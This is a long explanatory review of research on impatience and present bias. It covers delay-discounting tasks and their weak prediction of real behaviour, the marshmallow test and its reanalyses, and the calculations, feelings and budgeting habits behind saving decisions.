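Ericson and Laibson explain how such adjustments could make people appear present-biased. Suppose a participant's plans for today are already full, but next week is still open. Any tasks she does today come on top of everything else, while next week she can make room for them by doing less of something else. She has a good reason to put off the tasks, even if she cares equally about both weeks. A week earlier, both workdays would have looked equally open, so she would have divided the tasks more evenly.

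People may also misjudge how easy the work will be later. The economists Breig, Gibson and Shrader used a work experiment to separate present bias from this optimism by looking at how people responded to information about their past choices. A person who puts off work because she wrongly expects to have more time next week can learn from that information, but it doesn't make the present less tempting. The results ruled out present bias as the only reason people changed their plans and were consistent with optimism. If optimism explains part of the 9% shift in Augenblick and colleagues' study, a β of 0.89 overstates their participants' present bias.

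Random selection of one decision could have the opposite effect. In week 2, Augenblick and colleagues' participants made ten decisions, each with only a 9% chance of affecting how much work they did that day. An option may be less tempting when it probably won't happen. Reddinger (2025) tested this by having workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect.

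Researchers therefore don't yet have an accurate value of β for work, let alone one that also applies to food and money. In *Time preference*, Cheung (2024) finds no gold standard for measuring time preferences and advises researchers to consider whether the preference they want to measure includes present bias and self-control problems. To study whether people will start an unpleasant job today, researchers need a task in which people might actually have to start one. Experiments with dated payments are far easier to run, but people's answers depend on how much cash they have, when they expect to be paid next and what it would cost them to borrow, as well as on their patience.

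## How are the tasks used to study impatience, and how much behaviour do they predict?

Researchers use delay-discounting tasks mainly to compare groups and to predict individual behaviour. They might ask whether people addicted to heroin discount money more steeply than people who don't use drugs, or whether people who discount steeply save less and smoke more. For both purposes, the task only has to rank people in roughly the right order. But before attributing a result to impatience, researchers have to consider other reasons for taking the earlier payment, such as needing cash that week.

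### People with and without an addiction

In a typical clinical study, researchers give the same choices to people with a diagnosis and a control group without it. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) used their 27-item questionnaire this way in *Heroin Addicts Have Higher Discount Rates for Delayed Rewards Than Non-Drug-Using Controls*. The participants were 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 controls of similar age, and each had a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. The heroin users' average discount rate was about twice that of the controls. Dozens of studies link higher discount rates to smoking, alcoholism, gambling and other problems, as Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) note in *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior*.

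Steep discounting may make people more likely to try heroin, or heroin use may make them discount more steeply. The heroin users may also have needed money sooner, or been less confident that the researchers would pay them in six months. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure discounting before anyone started using the drug and compare people in similar financial circumstances. Comparing addicted people with non-users also exaggerates how well a discount rate distinguishes people in general, because it leaves out everyone in between.

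Some researchers have proposed that steep discounting contributes to many mental health problems. Burghoorn, Roelofs and colleagues (2026), in *Intertemporal Impatience Across Mental Health in a Community Sample*, tested this idea in 899 adults in their thirties from the area around Nijmegen in the Netherlands. Most had no clinical disorder, and the study did not compare diagnosed groups. Participants made five hypothetical choices between €100 today and a larger sum in a year. They also completed questionnaires that gave 28 measures of mental health, broadly defined, including drug use, depression, aggression and impulsivity.

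Impatience was weakly related to only a few of the 28 measures. Its correlation was 0.10 with nicotine use, 0.10 with aggression in response to provocation, and 0.14 and 0.15 with two kinds of impulsivity. These links remained after Burghoorn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and income. They found no clear link with alcohol use or gambling. When they grouped the measures into seven broader dimensions, impatience was related only to impulsivity, and not to the dimension that combined depression, anxiety and stress.

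Burghoorn and colleagues then looked at the individual questions behind the impulsivity result. Discounting was most strongly linked to a tendency to spend money instead of saving it, with a standardised coefficient of 0.26 (on a scale similar to a correlation). Its link with acting before thinking was weaker, at 0.11. The task therefore reflected how people handle money more than general impulsiveness. These results count against the idea that steep discounting is common to all kinds of mental distress. They don't contradict the clinical comparisons, since a mostly healthy sample includes few people with severe problems.

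### People in different countries

To compare countries, researchers need offers that are worth about the same everywhere. A network of researchers gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a hypothetical choice between about 10% of the local average monthly household income now and a sum 10% larger in a year. For Americans, the choice was $500 or $550. The later sum rose to $600 and then $750 for participants who kept taking the earlier one, and fell to $510 and then $505 for those who kept choosing to wait. The researchers combined these answers with others about losses, larger sums and later dates into a score from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient).

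The average score ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Even so, differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores, so people varied much more within countries than between them. The samples were not representative, because the researchers recruited most participants through online discussions, social media and local organisations.

Discounting was much steeper where inflation was high, but people there were not necessarily less patient. If prices rise by 50% a year, even the largest later sum in the first set of questions, $750, will buy no more in a year than $500 buys today. Countries with greater income inequality also had higher scores, although a person's own income relative to the local median made almost no difference. To interpret a national average as a measure of patience, researchers would have to account for expected inflation, local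 interest rates and whether people trust that promised payments will arrive.

### People of different ages

Younger children are generally less patient than young adults. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bettinger and Slonim in which a third of children aged five to seven turned down a 150% return for waiting two months. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that discounting declines from childhood into adolescence and young adulthood.

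Age makes little difference to how much adults discount delayed rewards. Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal discounting across adulthood*, combined 37 studies with a total of 104,737 participants. The correlation between age and discounting was −0.068, so older people discounted very slightly less, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.170 to 0.035 and included zero. The result didn't depend on whether the rewards were real or how long the delays were. In 12 data sets with individual answers, Seaman and colleagues found little sign that middle-aged people differed from both the young and the old.

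*Aging and Economic Preferences*, another meta-analysis, combined 125 estimates and found a correlation of −0.04. This was statistically significant, but it fell within the range the researchers had defined as too small to matter.

An average near zero could still result from differences that cancel out. In *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2024) compared people aged 35 to 50 with people aged 65 to 80. The groups discounted similarly at household incomes above $80,000, but differently at incomes below $50,000. The result may also depend on the reward. In *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023) report a link between age and how people discounted the use of their time, but no such link for money.

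All 37 studies in Seaman and colleagues' analysis compared people of different ages at one point in time. A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old grew up in different decades, and probably differ in savings, debts and number of dependants. To conclude that ageing leaves patience unchanged, researchers would have to assume that these differences don't affect the answers, or that their effects cancel out. Following the same people for decades would remove the differences between generations, but their finances would still change as they aged.

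### Giving the same answers months later

If discounting is a lasting trait, people should give similar answers when they repeat the task. Bartels, Li and Bharti tested this in *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?* by giving 1,308 Americans the same online survey twice, about four and a half months apart. Participants made 12 choices between hypothetical payments, such as $816 now or $860 in three months, and were scored on how many times they chose the later payment.

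The correlation between people's first and second scores, known as the retest reliability, was 0.70, compared with 0.86 for conscientiousness, 0.83 for an impulsiveness questionnaire, and 0.37 for a single question about risk. Bartels and colleagues also gave participants a second discounting task to estimate β and δ, the parameters of the beta-delta formula. The retest reliability was 0.63 for both.

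Other studies found a wider range. Cohen and colleagues report that Kirby found retest correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 over periods of five weeks and one year. When Meier and Sprenger tested people with low and middle incomes a year apart, the correlation was about 0.44 for the choices, 0.36 for β and 0.25 for δ. A simple count of people's choices is therefore a better way to rank them than an estimate of present bias (β).

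A person who is short of money in both December and April, or who distrusts researchers in both months, will give similar answers each time, so stable answers don't prove that patience is stable.

### Predicting single behaviours

Chabris and colleagues tested whether discount rates predict everyday behaviour in three samples totalling 555 people. Participants answered the 27-item questionnaire with a one-in-six chance of receiving one of their choices. They also reported behaviours whose costs or benefits come later, such as smoking, exercise, flossing, saving and gambling.

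The correlations were weak, and none was above 0.28. Cohen and colleagues report a median R² of 0.005 across 20 comparisons. R², here the square of the correlation, is the share of the differences in people's behaviour that the discount rate accounts for, so in a typical comparison that share was half of one percent. For combined measures of behaviour, they put it at about 10%.

The three samples differed a good deal, however.

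| Sample | People | Behaviours combined | Variation accounted for by the discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of body weight | 126 | 4 | 14.6% |
| Study of cognitive ability | 103 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Internet survey | 326 | 14 | About 1% |

The internet sample was the largest and covered the most behaviours, but it gave the weakest result. Chabris and colleagues suspect that its answers were less reliable because people completed the survey outside the laboratory. Some of its results were the opposite of what was expected. After adjustment for age, sex, education and cognitive ability, steeper discounters reported exercising more, flossing more, seeing the dentist more often and following prescriptions more closely, although only the prescription result was statistically significant.

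Bartels and colleagues covered more behaviours in a larger sample. Their 1,308 participants reported on 36 behaviours in both surveys, from paying off credit cards to leaving dirty dishes overnight. Patience in the task was significantly correlated with 20 of the 36, but in a sample this large, even a correlation of 0.06 is significant. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.07, the same as in Chabris and colleagues' study.

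The table shows some of the results. A positive correlation means that people who chose more of the later payments did more of the behaviour. The last column gives the standardised coefficient after adjusting for 15 other characteristics.

| Behaviour | Correlation | Experts' average forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the credit card balance in full | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Accumulating wealth | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
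| Reaching a high level of education | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Saving a high percentage of income | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Not smoking | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Arriving on time for meetings | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Starting tasks and assignments early | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Exercising | −0.01 | 0.14 | −0.01 |

The laboratory task predicted financial behaviour best, perhaps because its questions are about money. It barely predicted whether people start tasks early, although putting off work is a standard example of impatience.

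The correlation between patience on the task and saving is 0.15. If both measures follow bell curves, this means about 55% of the more patient half of the sample save more than the median person, compared with 45% of the less patient half. Knowing someone's answers to the task therefore hardly improves a guess about whether she saves. But in a population of a million, the more patient half would include about 48,000 more above-median savers than the other half.

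### Other predictors and experts' forecasts

A small correlation might be the best anyone can expect, so Bartels and colleagues compared the task with the 15 other characteristics, which included age, gender, parents' education, five personality traits, impulsiveness, financial literacy and numeracy. Patience in the task ranked near the middle as a predictor of the behaviours. Age, extraversion and the impulsiveness questionnaire gave more significant results, and typically larger ones. This is disappointing for the task, because the researchers had chosen the behaviours for their delayed consequences.

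Chabris and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the discount rate. In their two laboratory samples, it predicted behaviour better on average than sex, age, education, depression symptoms or cognitive ability. However, they compared it with fewer predictors and did not include the personality and impulsiveness measures that predicted behaviour well in the later study. In their internet survey, cognitive ability predicted individual behaviours better than the discount rate did.

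Bartels and colleagues also asked 55 researchers who study time preference to forecast the 36 correlations. Each received $100, and the most accurate could direct a $500 donation to charity. The forecasts averaged 0.11, while the actual correlations averaged 0.08. The experts significantly overestimated 16 of the correlations and underestimated 6. Their forecasts were too high for all ten of the weakest correlations, including the one for starting tasks early.

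The experts did have some idea of which correlations would be larger. Their averaged forecasts correlated at 0.60 with the actual results, while individual experts' forecasts correlated at only 0.28 on average. Experts with more years of research or more projects on the subject were not more accurate.

### Why a weak correlation can still matter

Measurement error weakens correlations. If the retest reliabilities of two measures are a and b, the correlation between them is √(a × b) times what it would be if both were perfectly reliable. The reliability was 0.70 for the discounting task and 0.76 for reported saving, so correcting for this raises the observed correlation of 0.15 to 0.15/√(0.70 × 0.76), or about 0.21. The correlation for starting tasks early rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. Unreliable answers therefore explain some, but not most, of why these correlations are weak.

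Single behaviours also have many causes besides patience. Whether someone smokes depends partly on cigarette taxes, whether her partner smokes and how her body responds to nicotine. Chabris and colleagues imagine 100 independent influences on smoking. If discounting mattered five times as much as each of the other 99, it would be by far the largest influence but account for only about 5% of the variation. In their weight study, discounting accounted for 5.9% of the variation in smoking.

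Adding several behaviours together can reveal a common cause. A tax on cigarettes affects smoking but not flossing, so influences of this kind tend to average out, whereas patience should push all the behaviours in the same direction. Suppose that each of n behaviours has a correlation r with patience and that they have nothing else in common. The share of the variation in their sum that patience accounts for is then

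n·r² / (n·r² + 1 − r²).

If patience correlates at 0.15 with each behaviour, it accounts for about 2% of the variation in one behaviour, 8% in the sum of four and 19% in the sum of ten.

Real behaviours can share influences other than patience. People who earn more, for example, may find it easier both to save and to pay off their credit cards. The ten financial behaviours in Bartels and colleagues' study had an average correlation of about 0.13 with the task, so the formula predicts that patience will account for about 15% of the variation in their sum. The actual correlation with the combined score was 0.27, or about 7% of the variation. Adding the behaviours together strengthens the influence of income as well as that of patience, so a higher correlation for a combined score doesn't prove that patience is the common cause.

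### Why a real correlation need not reflect impatience

Some people wait for the later payment because they are good with numbers. Cohen and colleagues note that a financially sophisticated person will recognise that a 50% return over three weeks is far better than anything a bank offers. The same knowledge could help her manage a mortgage or avoid late fees, so her choices in the task would predict her finances even if she were no more patient than anyone else.

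The size of the correlations makes this explanation plausible. In Bartels and colleagues' sample, numeracy correlated at 0.21 with patience in the task. If numeracy also correlated at 0.33 with some behaviour, and patience had no effect on that behaviour, the task would still correlate with it at 0.21 × 0.33, or 0.07, which is as large as the typical correlation in the study.

Researchers can check for this by adjusting for numeracy and other characteristics. In Bartels and colleagues' study, this reduced the link with education from 0.16 to 0.03, but the link with saving only from 0.15 to 0.13. Numeracy, financial literacy and personality therefore explain little of the link with saving. Adjusting for age, gender and income did not significantly change any of the 36 results. But the 15 characteristics did not include how much cash people had available or whether they trusted the researchers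 to pay.

Trust could matter most when the wait is long. Cohen and colleagues describe a Swedish study by Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl, in which about 12,000 children aged 13 said whether they would prefer the equivalent of $130 now or $1,300 in five years. The 13% who preferred the earlier sum went on to have lower earnings, less education, more unemployment and a higher risk of early death. A child who turns down ten times as much money may be very impatient, but she may also have learned that adults don't keep their promises, or live in a family that needs the money now. Either circumstance could affect her later life in ways unrelated to impatience.

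Access to cash complicates a well-known result about borrowing. In *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010), Meier and Sprenger offered low- and middle-income people choices between real payments and compared their answers with their credit reports and tax returns. According to Cohen and colleagues, 36% of participants were present-biased and 9% showed the opposite pattern. Present-biased participants were more likely to have credit card debt, but participants' discount rates, measured separately from present bias, were unrelated to debt.

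One would expect this if people intend to pay off their cards next month and then change their minds when the month arrives. But a person who has run out of money before payday would also borrow on her card and seem present-biased. Carvalho and colleagues' payday experiment showed that a temporary shortage of cash can make people seem present-biased in choices about money without changing how they schedule work. Meier and Sprenger adjusted for income and available credit, which makes a cash shortage a less likely explanation, but they could not rule it out because two people with the same yearly income and credit limit may be short of cash at different times of the month.

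### The marshmallow test

In Mischel's marshmallow test, unlike in a delay-discounting task, a child has to keep waiting for the better treat without knowing how long the adult will be gone. A child may stop waiting because she discounts steeply, because she finds it hard to sit still, or because she thinks the wait will be long.

People's choices and their ability to keep waiting may also change differently with age. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* describes a study that measured both in about 100 people, from children to older adults. The five age groups discounted at different rates, but their performance on two waiting tasks did not clearly differ. With only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in waiting.

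The test became famous because of follow-up studies of children from a nursery school at Stanford University. Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990) reported the main results in *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies from Preschool Delay of Gratification*. In one version of the test, the treats were in plain view and nobody suggested how to pass the time. Children who waited longer in this version tended to score higher years later on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with correlations of 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for mathematics. These figures come from only 35 children, so the true correlation for mathematics could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75.

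*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used a larger and more varied sample than the original marshmallow studies. It concentrated on about 550 children whose mothers had not completed college, and compared how long the children waited at age four with their school achievement at 15. The correlation was about half the size of those in the original studies, and it fell by a further two thirds after adjusting for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Most of the difference in achievement was between children who gave up within 20 seconds and everyone else. Waiting time had little relation to behaviour problems at age 15.

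Links with adult outcomes are even weaker. In *Delay of Gratification and Adult Outcomes*, Sperber, Vandell and colleagues (2024) followed 702 children to age 26. Children who had waited longer had slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index (correlations of 0.17 and −0.17), but almost none of the links examined was significant after the researchers adjusted for background.

In *Predicting Mid-Life Capital Formation*, Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2020) surveyed 113 of the original Stanford children in their late forties. How long they had waited in nursery school had an average correlation of only 0.02 with 11 outcomes such as wealth, income and education. Combining the waiting times with self-control questionnaires from ages 17, 27 and 37 raised the average correlation to 0.19. As with the discounting tasks, a combination of measures predicted more than a single brief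 test, although the later questionnaires may also have done better because they were closer in time to the outcomes.

Giving up may also be reasonable for a child who has cause to doubt that the larger reward will come. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested this with 28 children in *Rational Snacking*. Before the marshmallow test, an adult promised each child better art supplies, then brought them to half the children and returned to the other half with an apology instead. The children who had received the supplies waited about 12 minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and the others waited about 3.

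McGuire and Kable (2013) argue in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* that even a child who trusts the adult completely may have good reason to stop waiting. Suppose a child thinks the adult is equally likely to return after 2 minutes or after 20, and the better treat is worth 12 minutes of waiting to her. At the start, her expected wait is 11 minutes, so waiting seems just worthwhile. If 2 minutes pass and the adult hasn't returned, she can infer that 18 minutes remain, which is longer than the treat is worth to her.

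Stopping after two minutes was her best plan from the beginning. Her preferences have not changed and she hasn't made a mistake, though to an observer she seems to have lost her self-control. By waiting two minutes, she gets a 50% chance of a treat that is worth 12 minutes of waiting to her. That chance is worth 6 minutes on average, so her net gain is 4 minutes. If she waited to the end, she would be sure of the treat but would wait 11 minutes on average, for a net gain of only 1 minute.

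The argument depends on what people believe about waiting times. If a child knows that the adult will return within 15 minutes, each minute that passes brings the treat closer and gives her more reason to continue. If she doesn't know how long the wait could be, a long delay may suggest that an even longer one remains. McGuire and Kable asked adults to predict the remaining wait in several everyday situations of this kind, and the adults predicted longer remaining waits when more time had already passed.

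In an earlier experiment, McGuire and Kable tested whether adults act on such expectations (*Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience*, 2012). Participants could wait for a reward or give up and move on to the next one. For some, the waits were spread evenly over a fixed range, so it was better to keep waiting. For others, most waits were short but a few were very long, so it was better to give up early. With experience, people in the first group waited longer than those in the second.

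## What must a person work out to decide how much of a paycheck to save?

Suppose a 35-year-old woman takes home $3,000 a month and could put $300 of her latest paycheck into a retirement account. If the account earns 4% a year after inflation, the $300 will grow to 300 × 1.04³⁰, or about $973 in today's prices, by the time she is 65. In a delay-discounting task, a researcher could ask her to choose between $300 today and $973 in 30 years. Nobody presents her with that choice on payday, so she may spend the $300 without ever considering the alternative.

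### What the task states and the saver must supply

The table compares the two situations.

| | In the task | On payday |
|---|---|---|
| Amount given up now | $300 | Any amount up to $3,000 |
| Amount received later | $973 | About $543 if the return is 2% a year, $1,723 if it is 6% |
| Date | In 30 years | Whenever she withdraws the money, all at once or gradually |
| Alternative | $300 today | Anything she could do with $300, from buying a coat to paying off a debt |
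| Keeping to the choice | The researcher holds the money | She has to leave the money alone for 30 years |

She also has to judge what the money is worth to her at each date, which depends on her future income and needs. Suppose her satisfaction each month equals the logarithm of her spending, so that a 10% increase in spending always adds the same satisfaction. Spending $2,700 this month instead of $3,000 lowers her satisfaction by ln(3,000/2,700), or 0.105 units. At 65, she will spread the $973 over a year, adding about $81 a month to her spending. This will add 0.63 units of satisfaction over that year if she would otherwise be living on $1,500 a month, but only 0.24 if she would be living on $4,000.

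If she discounts satisfaction at 4% a year, satisfaction 30 years from now counts about 31% as much as satisfaction today. The later gain is therefore worth 0.19 units to her today if she will be living on $1,500 a month, and 0.07 if she will be living on $4,000. She should save the $300 in the first case and spend it in the second, although she is equally patient in both.

The value of saving this $300 also depends on what she does with later paychecks. At the same return, she will have about $206,000 after 30 years if she saves $300 every month, but only $973 if she saves just this once. That $973 may be worth more to her if she saves nothing else, because she will be poorer. But if she is saving for something she can't buy in part, this $300 is worth more if she keeps saving. *Savings subgoals and reference points* gives the example of saving for a $3,000 used car $5 at a time. Buying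 a latte today would hardly delay the car, but the $5 helps to buy the car only if she goes on saving.

Her discount rate is therefore only one of several things she needs to know to choose an amount. This is partly why, as Cohen and colleagues point out, measures of time preference predict such behaviour only weakly.

### Choosing one date or dividing the money

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, distinguish two kinds of decision about waiting. The laboratory task is a point problem, in which a person picks a single date on which to collect a reward. She should wait while the reward is growing faster than she discounts it, and collect it when the two rates become equal. Saving from a paycheck is usually a path problem, in which she has a stock of something that grows over time, such as money, and continually decides how much of it to use and how much to keep.

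Diminishing returns turn the first kind of problem into the second. Suppose our saver has only the $3,000 to live on for two months, this one and one 30 years from now. The table shows how much she should save at two discount rates, depending on how satisfaction rises with spending.

| Yearly discount rate | Satisfaction proportional to spending | Satisfaction equal to the logarithm of spending |
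|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3,000 | $875 |
| 7.6% | Nothing | $300 |

If her satisfaction is proportional to spending, she puts all the money on one date, as in the convex time budget. A saved dollar becomes $3.24. At a discount rate of 3%, that is worth $1.34 to her today, so she saves every dollar. At 7.6%, it is worth 36 cents, so she saves none.

If her satisfaction equals the logarithm of spending, the first dollars she saves are extremely valuable, because without them she would have nothing to live on later. Each further dollar adds less to her later satisfaction and takes more from her satisfaction now. She stops when the last dollar is worth the same to her whether she spends it now or saves it. At a discount rate of 7.6%, she saves $300, even though she discounts the future faster than her money grows.

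With many dates instead of two, she has to balance all of them. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the best plan satisfies a rule that economists already use,

r − η·g = ρ,

where r is the return on savings, ρ (rho) is her discount rate and g is the growth rate of her spending. The number η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to her, and is 1 for logarithmic satisfaction. With a return of 4% and a discount rate of 2%, she should plan for her spending to grow by 2% a year.

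To get from this rule to an amount to save from this paycheck, she has to forecast her income for the rest of her life and work out what level of spending it can support. If she expects large pay rises, the best plan may be to save nothing now, or to borrow. When her income or the return changes, she has to work out the amount again.

The rule describes the best plan, but Tannira and Bettencourt did not test whether people follow it. They note that psychologists and behavioural economists have rarely studied path problems. Their analysis also shows that it is hard to infer impatience from low saving, because someone who expects her savings to grow more slowly behaves just like someone who discounts more steeply.

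### A concrete purchase and a vague alternative

Few people could do these calculations, so something else must usually stop them from spending everything. The behavioural scientists Scott Rick and George Loewenstein have proposed an explanation based on how differently people experience the two sides of the decision. If our saver is considering a $300 coat, she can see it and try it on. Buying it would mean giving up something delayed and poorly defined, which might be part of a holiday, a car repair or a few weeks of retirement income. An abstract for Rick's talk *The Pain of Paying* contrasts this vagueness with the explicit trade-offs of laboratory tasks.

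In the standard economic account, the price of a coat deters a buyer only by making her think of the pleasure she will have to forgo. In *Tightwads and Spendthrifts*, Rick, Cryder and Loewenstein (2008) doubt that such a vague thought could outweigh the appeal of the coat, and suggest that most people would spend compulsively if they relied on it alone. Instead, people feel an immediate discomfort at the prospect of spending, which Prelec and Loewenstein had called the pain of paying in *The Red and the Black* (1998). Their example is a taxi passenger who enjoys the ride less because the meter is ticking. A buyer can weigh this discomfort against the pleasure of the coat without working out what else she could do with the money.

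Loewenstein and O'Donoghue argue in *We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way* that people train themselves, or learn from parents and schools, to feel guilt or fear when they give in to temptation. People may acquire these feelings because they are useful.

Some evidence for the pain of paying comes from a brain-imaging experiment by Knutson and colleagues. Participants saw a product, then its price, and then decided whether to buy it. Rick and colleagues report that the insula, a brain region that also responds to disgusting smells and social exclusion, was more active when the price appeared if participants went on to reject the product. This fits with their finding the price unpleasant. But the insula is active in many mental states, and its activity doesn't show that discomfort caused them to reject the product.

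The pain of paying is at best a rough guide to the opportunity cost. Paying $300 by card may hurt less than paying it in cash, even though the amount spent is the same. The pain also doesn't depend on whether the money would have grown at 2% or 6%.

### Overlooking what else the money could buy

Some buyers seem not to consider other uses for their money unless they are reminded of them. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was "not buy", 75% said they would buy it. When the alternative was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases, 55% did.

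In another experiment, people could choose a $399 iPod, a $299 iPod with less memory, or neither. Among those who bought an iPod, the share choosing the cheaper one rose from 37% to 73% when they were told it would leave them $100 in cash. In an experiment with real money and mugs, a similar reminder raised the share choosing the cheaper mug from 40% to 60%, but only 88 students took part and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

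The reminder might have worked just by drawing attention to the price difference. To check this, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues offered business students a $700 stereo or a better one for $1,000. With no reminder, 59% chose the cheaper stereo. Telling students that the cheaper stereo would leave them with $300 raised that share to 82%, but telling them that the better stereo meant spending $300 more did not raise it. In a further experiment, students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo before choosing. Among those who were not reminded of the leftover money, 13% mentioned something else they could buy, compared with 30% of those who were reminded.

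Thinking of particular alternatives also changed people's choices. After students listed other things they would like to buy for about $20, the share choosing the cheaper of two phones rose from 30% to 47%. But the stereo reminder was much less effective when the suggested use of the $300 was a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. So how expensive a $300 coat seems to our saver could depend on which other use of the money comes to mind.

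Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues expected people with very little money to be an exception to opportunity cost neglect, because a tight budget forces them to compare one purchase with another. In *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*, Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues (2018) replicated the neglect across five experiments with 2,325 people but did not find this exception. Reminders had as strong an effect on people with low incomes as on those with high incomes.

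These experiments were about purchases, and the reminders mostly suggested other purchases, so they don't show that people would save more for retirement if reminded that they could. There is some evidence of a similar neglect in choices between dated payments, where people can see the later amount. *Active Consideration of Future Health Can Be Prompted by Simple Health Messages* cites work by Read and colleagues showing that people pay more attention to the immediate opportunity cost than to the later one. Unlike people making those choices, our saver isn't shown a later amount on payday.

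### Tightwads and spendthrifts

If a feeling controls spending, we would expect people who feel it too strongly to spend less than they would like, and people who feel it too weakly to spend more. Rick and colleagues used a four-item scale to measure how far people's usual spending differs from what they consider ideal. Of 13,327 respondents, 24% were "tightwads", who spend too little by their own standards, and 15% were "spendthrifts", who spend too much. The other 60% reported little conflict.

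The table compares the two groups' finances.

| | Tightwads | Spendthrifts |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card users who carry debt | 20% | 60% |
| Savings of $10,000 or less | 24% | 52% |
| Savings of more than $250,000 | 28% | 12% |
| Income of more than $100,000 | 27% | 23% |

These differences are large, but they don't show that the pain of paying causes people to save. A person with credit card debt has good reason to say that she spends more than she would like, so the scale and the debt partly measure the same thing. Also, most respondents were *New York Times* readers who had followed a link in an article about spending, and they were wealthier and better educated than Americans in general.

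Among 709 people who also answered two matching questions, scores on the scale correlated only weakly (0.12) with discount rates, which measure impatience. People who found spending painful were also hardly more likely to enjoy saving (a correlation of 0.08). Two people could therefore save the same $300 for different reasons, one because buying the coat would be painful and the other because she likes to see her balance rise.

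Rick and colleagues also tried to change how painful a payment felt. They asked students to imagine that a free box of DVDs would arrive in four weeks, or overnight for a fee. When they described it as a "$5 fee", 8% of tightwads and 39% of spendthrifts said they would pay. When they called it a "small $5 fee", 28% of tightwads and 37% of spendthrifts did. Adding the word "small" made tightwads more willing to pay to avoid the wait. The experiment included only 88 tightwads, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The tightwads may also have taken the word as information that $5 was a low price for overnight delivery.

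A second experiment gives better evidence. In it, 440 tightwads and 256 spendthrifts imagined paying $100 for a massage, either for pleasure or because a doctor had recommended it for back pain. Tightwads were much less likely than spendthrifts to buy the massage for pleasure (23% compared with 49%), but nearly as likely to buy it for back pain (69% compared with 78%). Participants also said paying for the medical massage would be less painful. But they might simply have valued the medical massage more, so the comparison can't isolate the pain of paying.

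### Budgeting one month at a time

A person can also make the decision easier by planning over a shorter period. Our saver might ask only whether she can get to the next payday on $2,700. Her decision may then depend on whether the $300 stays in this month's budget, not on how many years it will be away.

In *Cross-Period Impatience* (2023), Jang and Urminsky tested whether people treat money differently when it falls outside their current budgeting period. In their first experiment, 1,318 people chose between an earlier payment of $35, $40 or $45 and $50 one month later. The earlier payment was due that day or after a delay of up to a year.

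| When the earlier payment was due | Share choosing to wait another month for $50 |
|---|---|
| Today | 51% |
| In 2 weeks | 52% |
| In 1 month | 51% |
| In 3 months | 67% |
| In 6 months | 80% |
| In 12 months | 78% |

Participants became more patient only when the earlier payment was three months away, whereas present-biased people should have become more patient as soon as it was two weeks away.

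In a second experiment with 1,338 people, Jang and Urminsky asked participants whether each payment fell in their current "financial period" or a future one. People were 28 percentage points less likely to wait when only the earlier payment fell in the current period. After the researchers accounted for this, it made almost no difference whether the earlier payment was due today. In a third experiment, the median participant's current period lasted one month.

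Participants in the second experiment sorted the payments after choosing, so they may have described their budgeting periods to fit their choices. Jang and Urminsky therefore set the periods themselves in later experiments, and they report the same effect. If the effect carries over to saving, our saver may be reluctant to move $300 out of this month's budget whether she will get it back in two months or in 30 years.

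### How households use food and credit

Participants in an experiment may not spend their payments when they get them. Evidence from everyday spending avoids this problem. The economist Jesse Shapiro (2005) studied American households that received food stamps, a monthly government benefit for buying groceries. Their food consumption fell by 10% to 15% over the benefit month, although they could have divided the food more evenly.

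An exponential discounter would have to be extremely impatient to eat this way. If her satisfaction equals the logarithm of the amount she eats and stored food earns no return, her consumption should fall at her discount rate. A drop of 10% to 15% in 30 days corresponds to a yearly rate of about 130% to 200%. At that rate, she would give next year's satisfaction less than 30% of the weight of today's and would have almost no reason to save for retirement.

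Present bias could produce the same drop in someone who is otherwise patient. Each day, she gives that day's meals slightly more weight and plans to divide the rest of the food equally among the remaining days. If she doesn't foresee that she will do the same tomorrow, a β of 0.97 would make her consumption fall by about 11.5% over 30 days. The drop could also occur because fresh food goes bad or because family members eat what they like before someone else does. Jang and Urminsky's financial periods are a less likely explanation for households that budget by the month, because all of these meals fall in the same period.

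Over longer periods, many American households seem both patient and impatient. They borrow on credit cards at high interest rates while building wealth in houses and retirement accounts. David Laibson, Peter Maxted and colleagues tried to explain this combination in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*. They simulated households that earn an uncertain income, can borrow on credit cards, and can put money into assets that are hard to sell. They looked for the discount function that brought the simulated households' debt and wealth closest to those of real households. The best match had a β of about 0.5 and a yearly δ of nearly 0.99.

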